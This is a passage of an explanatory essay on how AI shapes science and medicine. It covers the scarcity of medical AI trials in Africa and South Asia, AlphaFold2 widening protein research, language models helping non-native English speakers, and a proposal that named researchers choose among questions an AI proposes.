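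Medical AI may be an example of epistemic injustice. According to *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 2.2% of 8,532 registered studies of AI in health care were in Africa and 1.0% in South Asia. A system that works in Boston may fail in a clinic with different patients and equipment, and without a local trial the doctors there may not find out. The count alone does not prove an injustice, since some clinics may need nurses or medicines more than they need AI.

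### Tools that widen access

AI can also direct attention to neglected subjects. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists had to work out through slow and expensive experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2's release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already available. Here AI supplied missing data instead of drawing scientists to subjects that already had data.

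AI can also bring more people into science. Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that language models had lowered barriers for scientists who were not native English speakers and led their users to a more varied set of earlier work. The early internet had a similar effect by making information easier to share. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites research by Ding and colleagues, who found that computer networks particularly helped women and scientists outside elite universities.

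Castro-Torres and colleagues found that countries in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria use AI in a larger share of their research than rich countries do. Sub-Saharan Africa produces few papers that use AI relative to its population. In most of the health and social sciences, papers that used AI were more likely to be retracted, so high use is not always a benefit. Using an AI tool also doesn't give scientists a say in its design or in which languages and diseases it covers.

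More capable AI may not have the same narrowing effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to add detail to familiar subjects, while highly capable AI makes new ones worth exploring. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) suggests that better systems could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. It recommends that AI be allowed to propose questions, but that a named researcher choose among them, within priorities set by stakeholders, and be able to give reasons. For a translation system, those stakeholders would include speakers of the language, and Masakhane has shown that they can also do much of the research.
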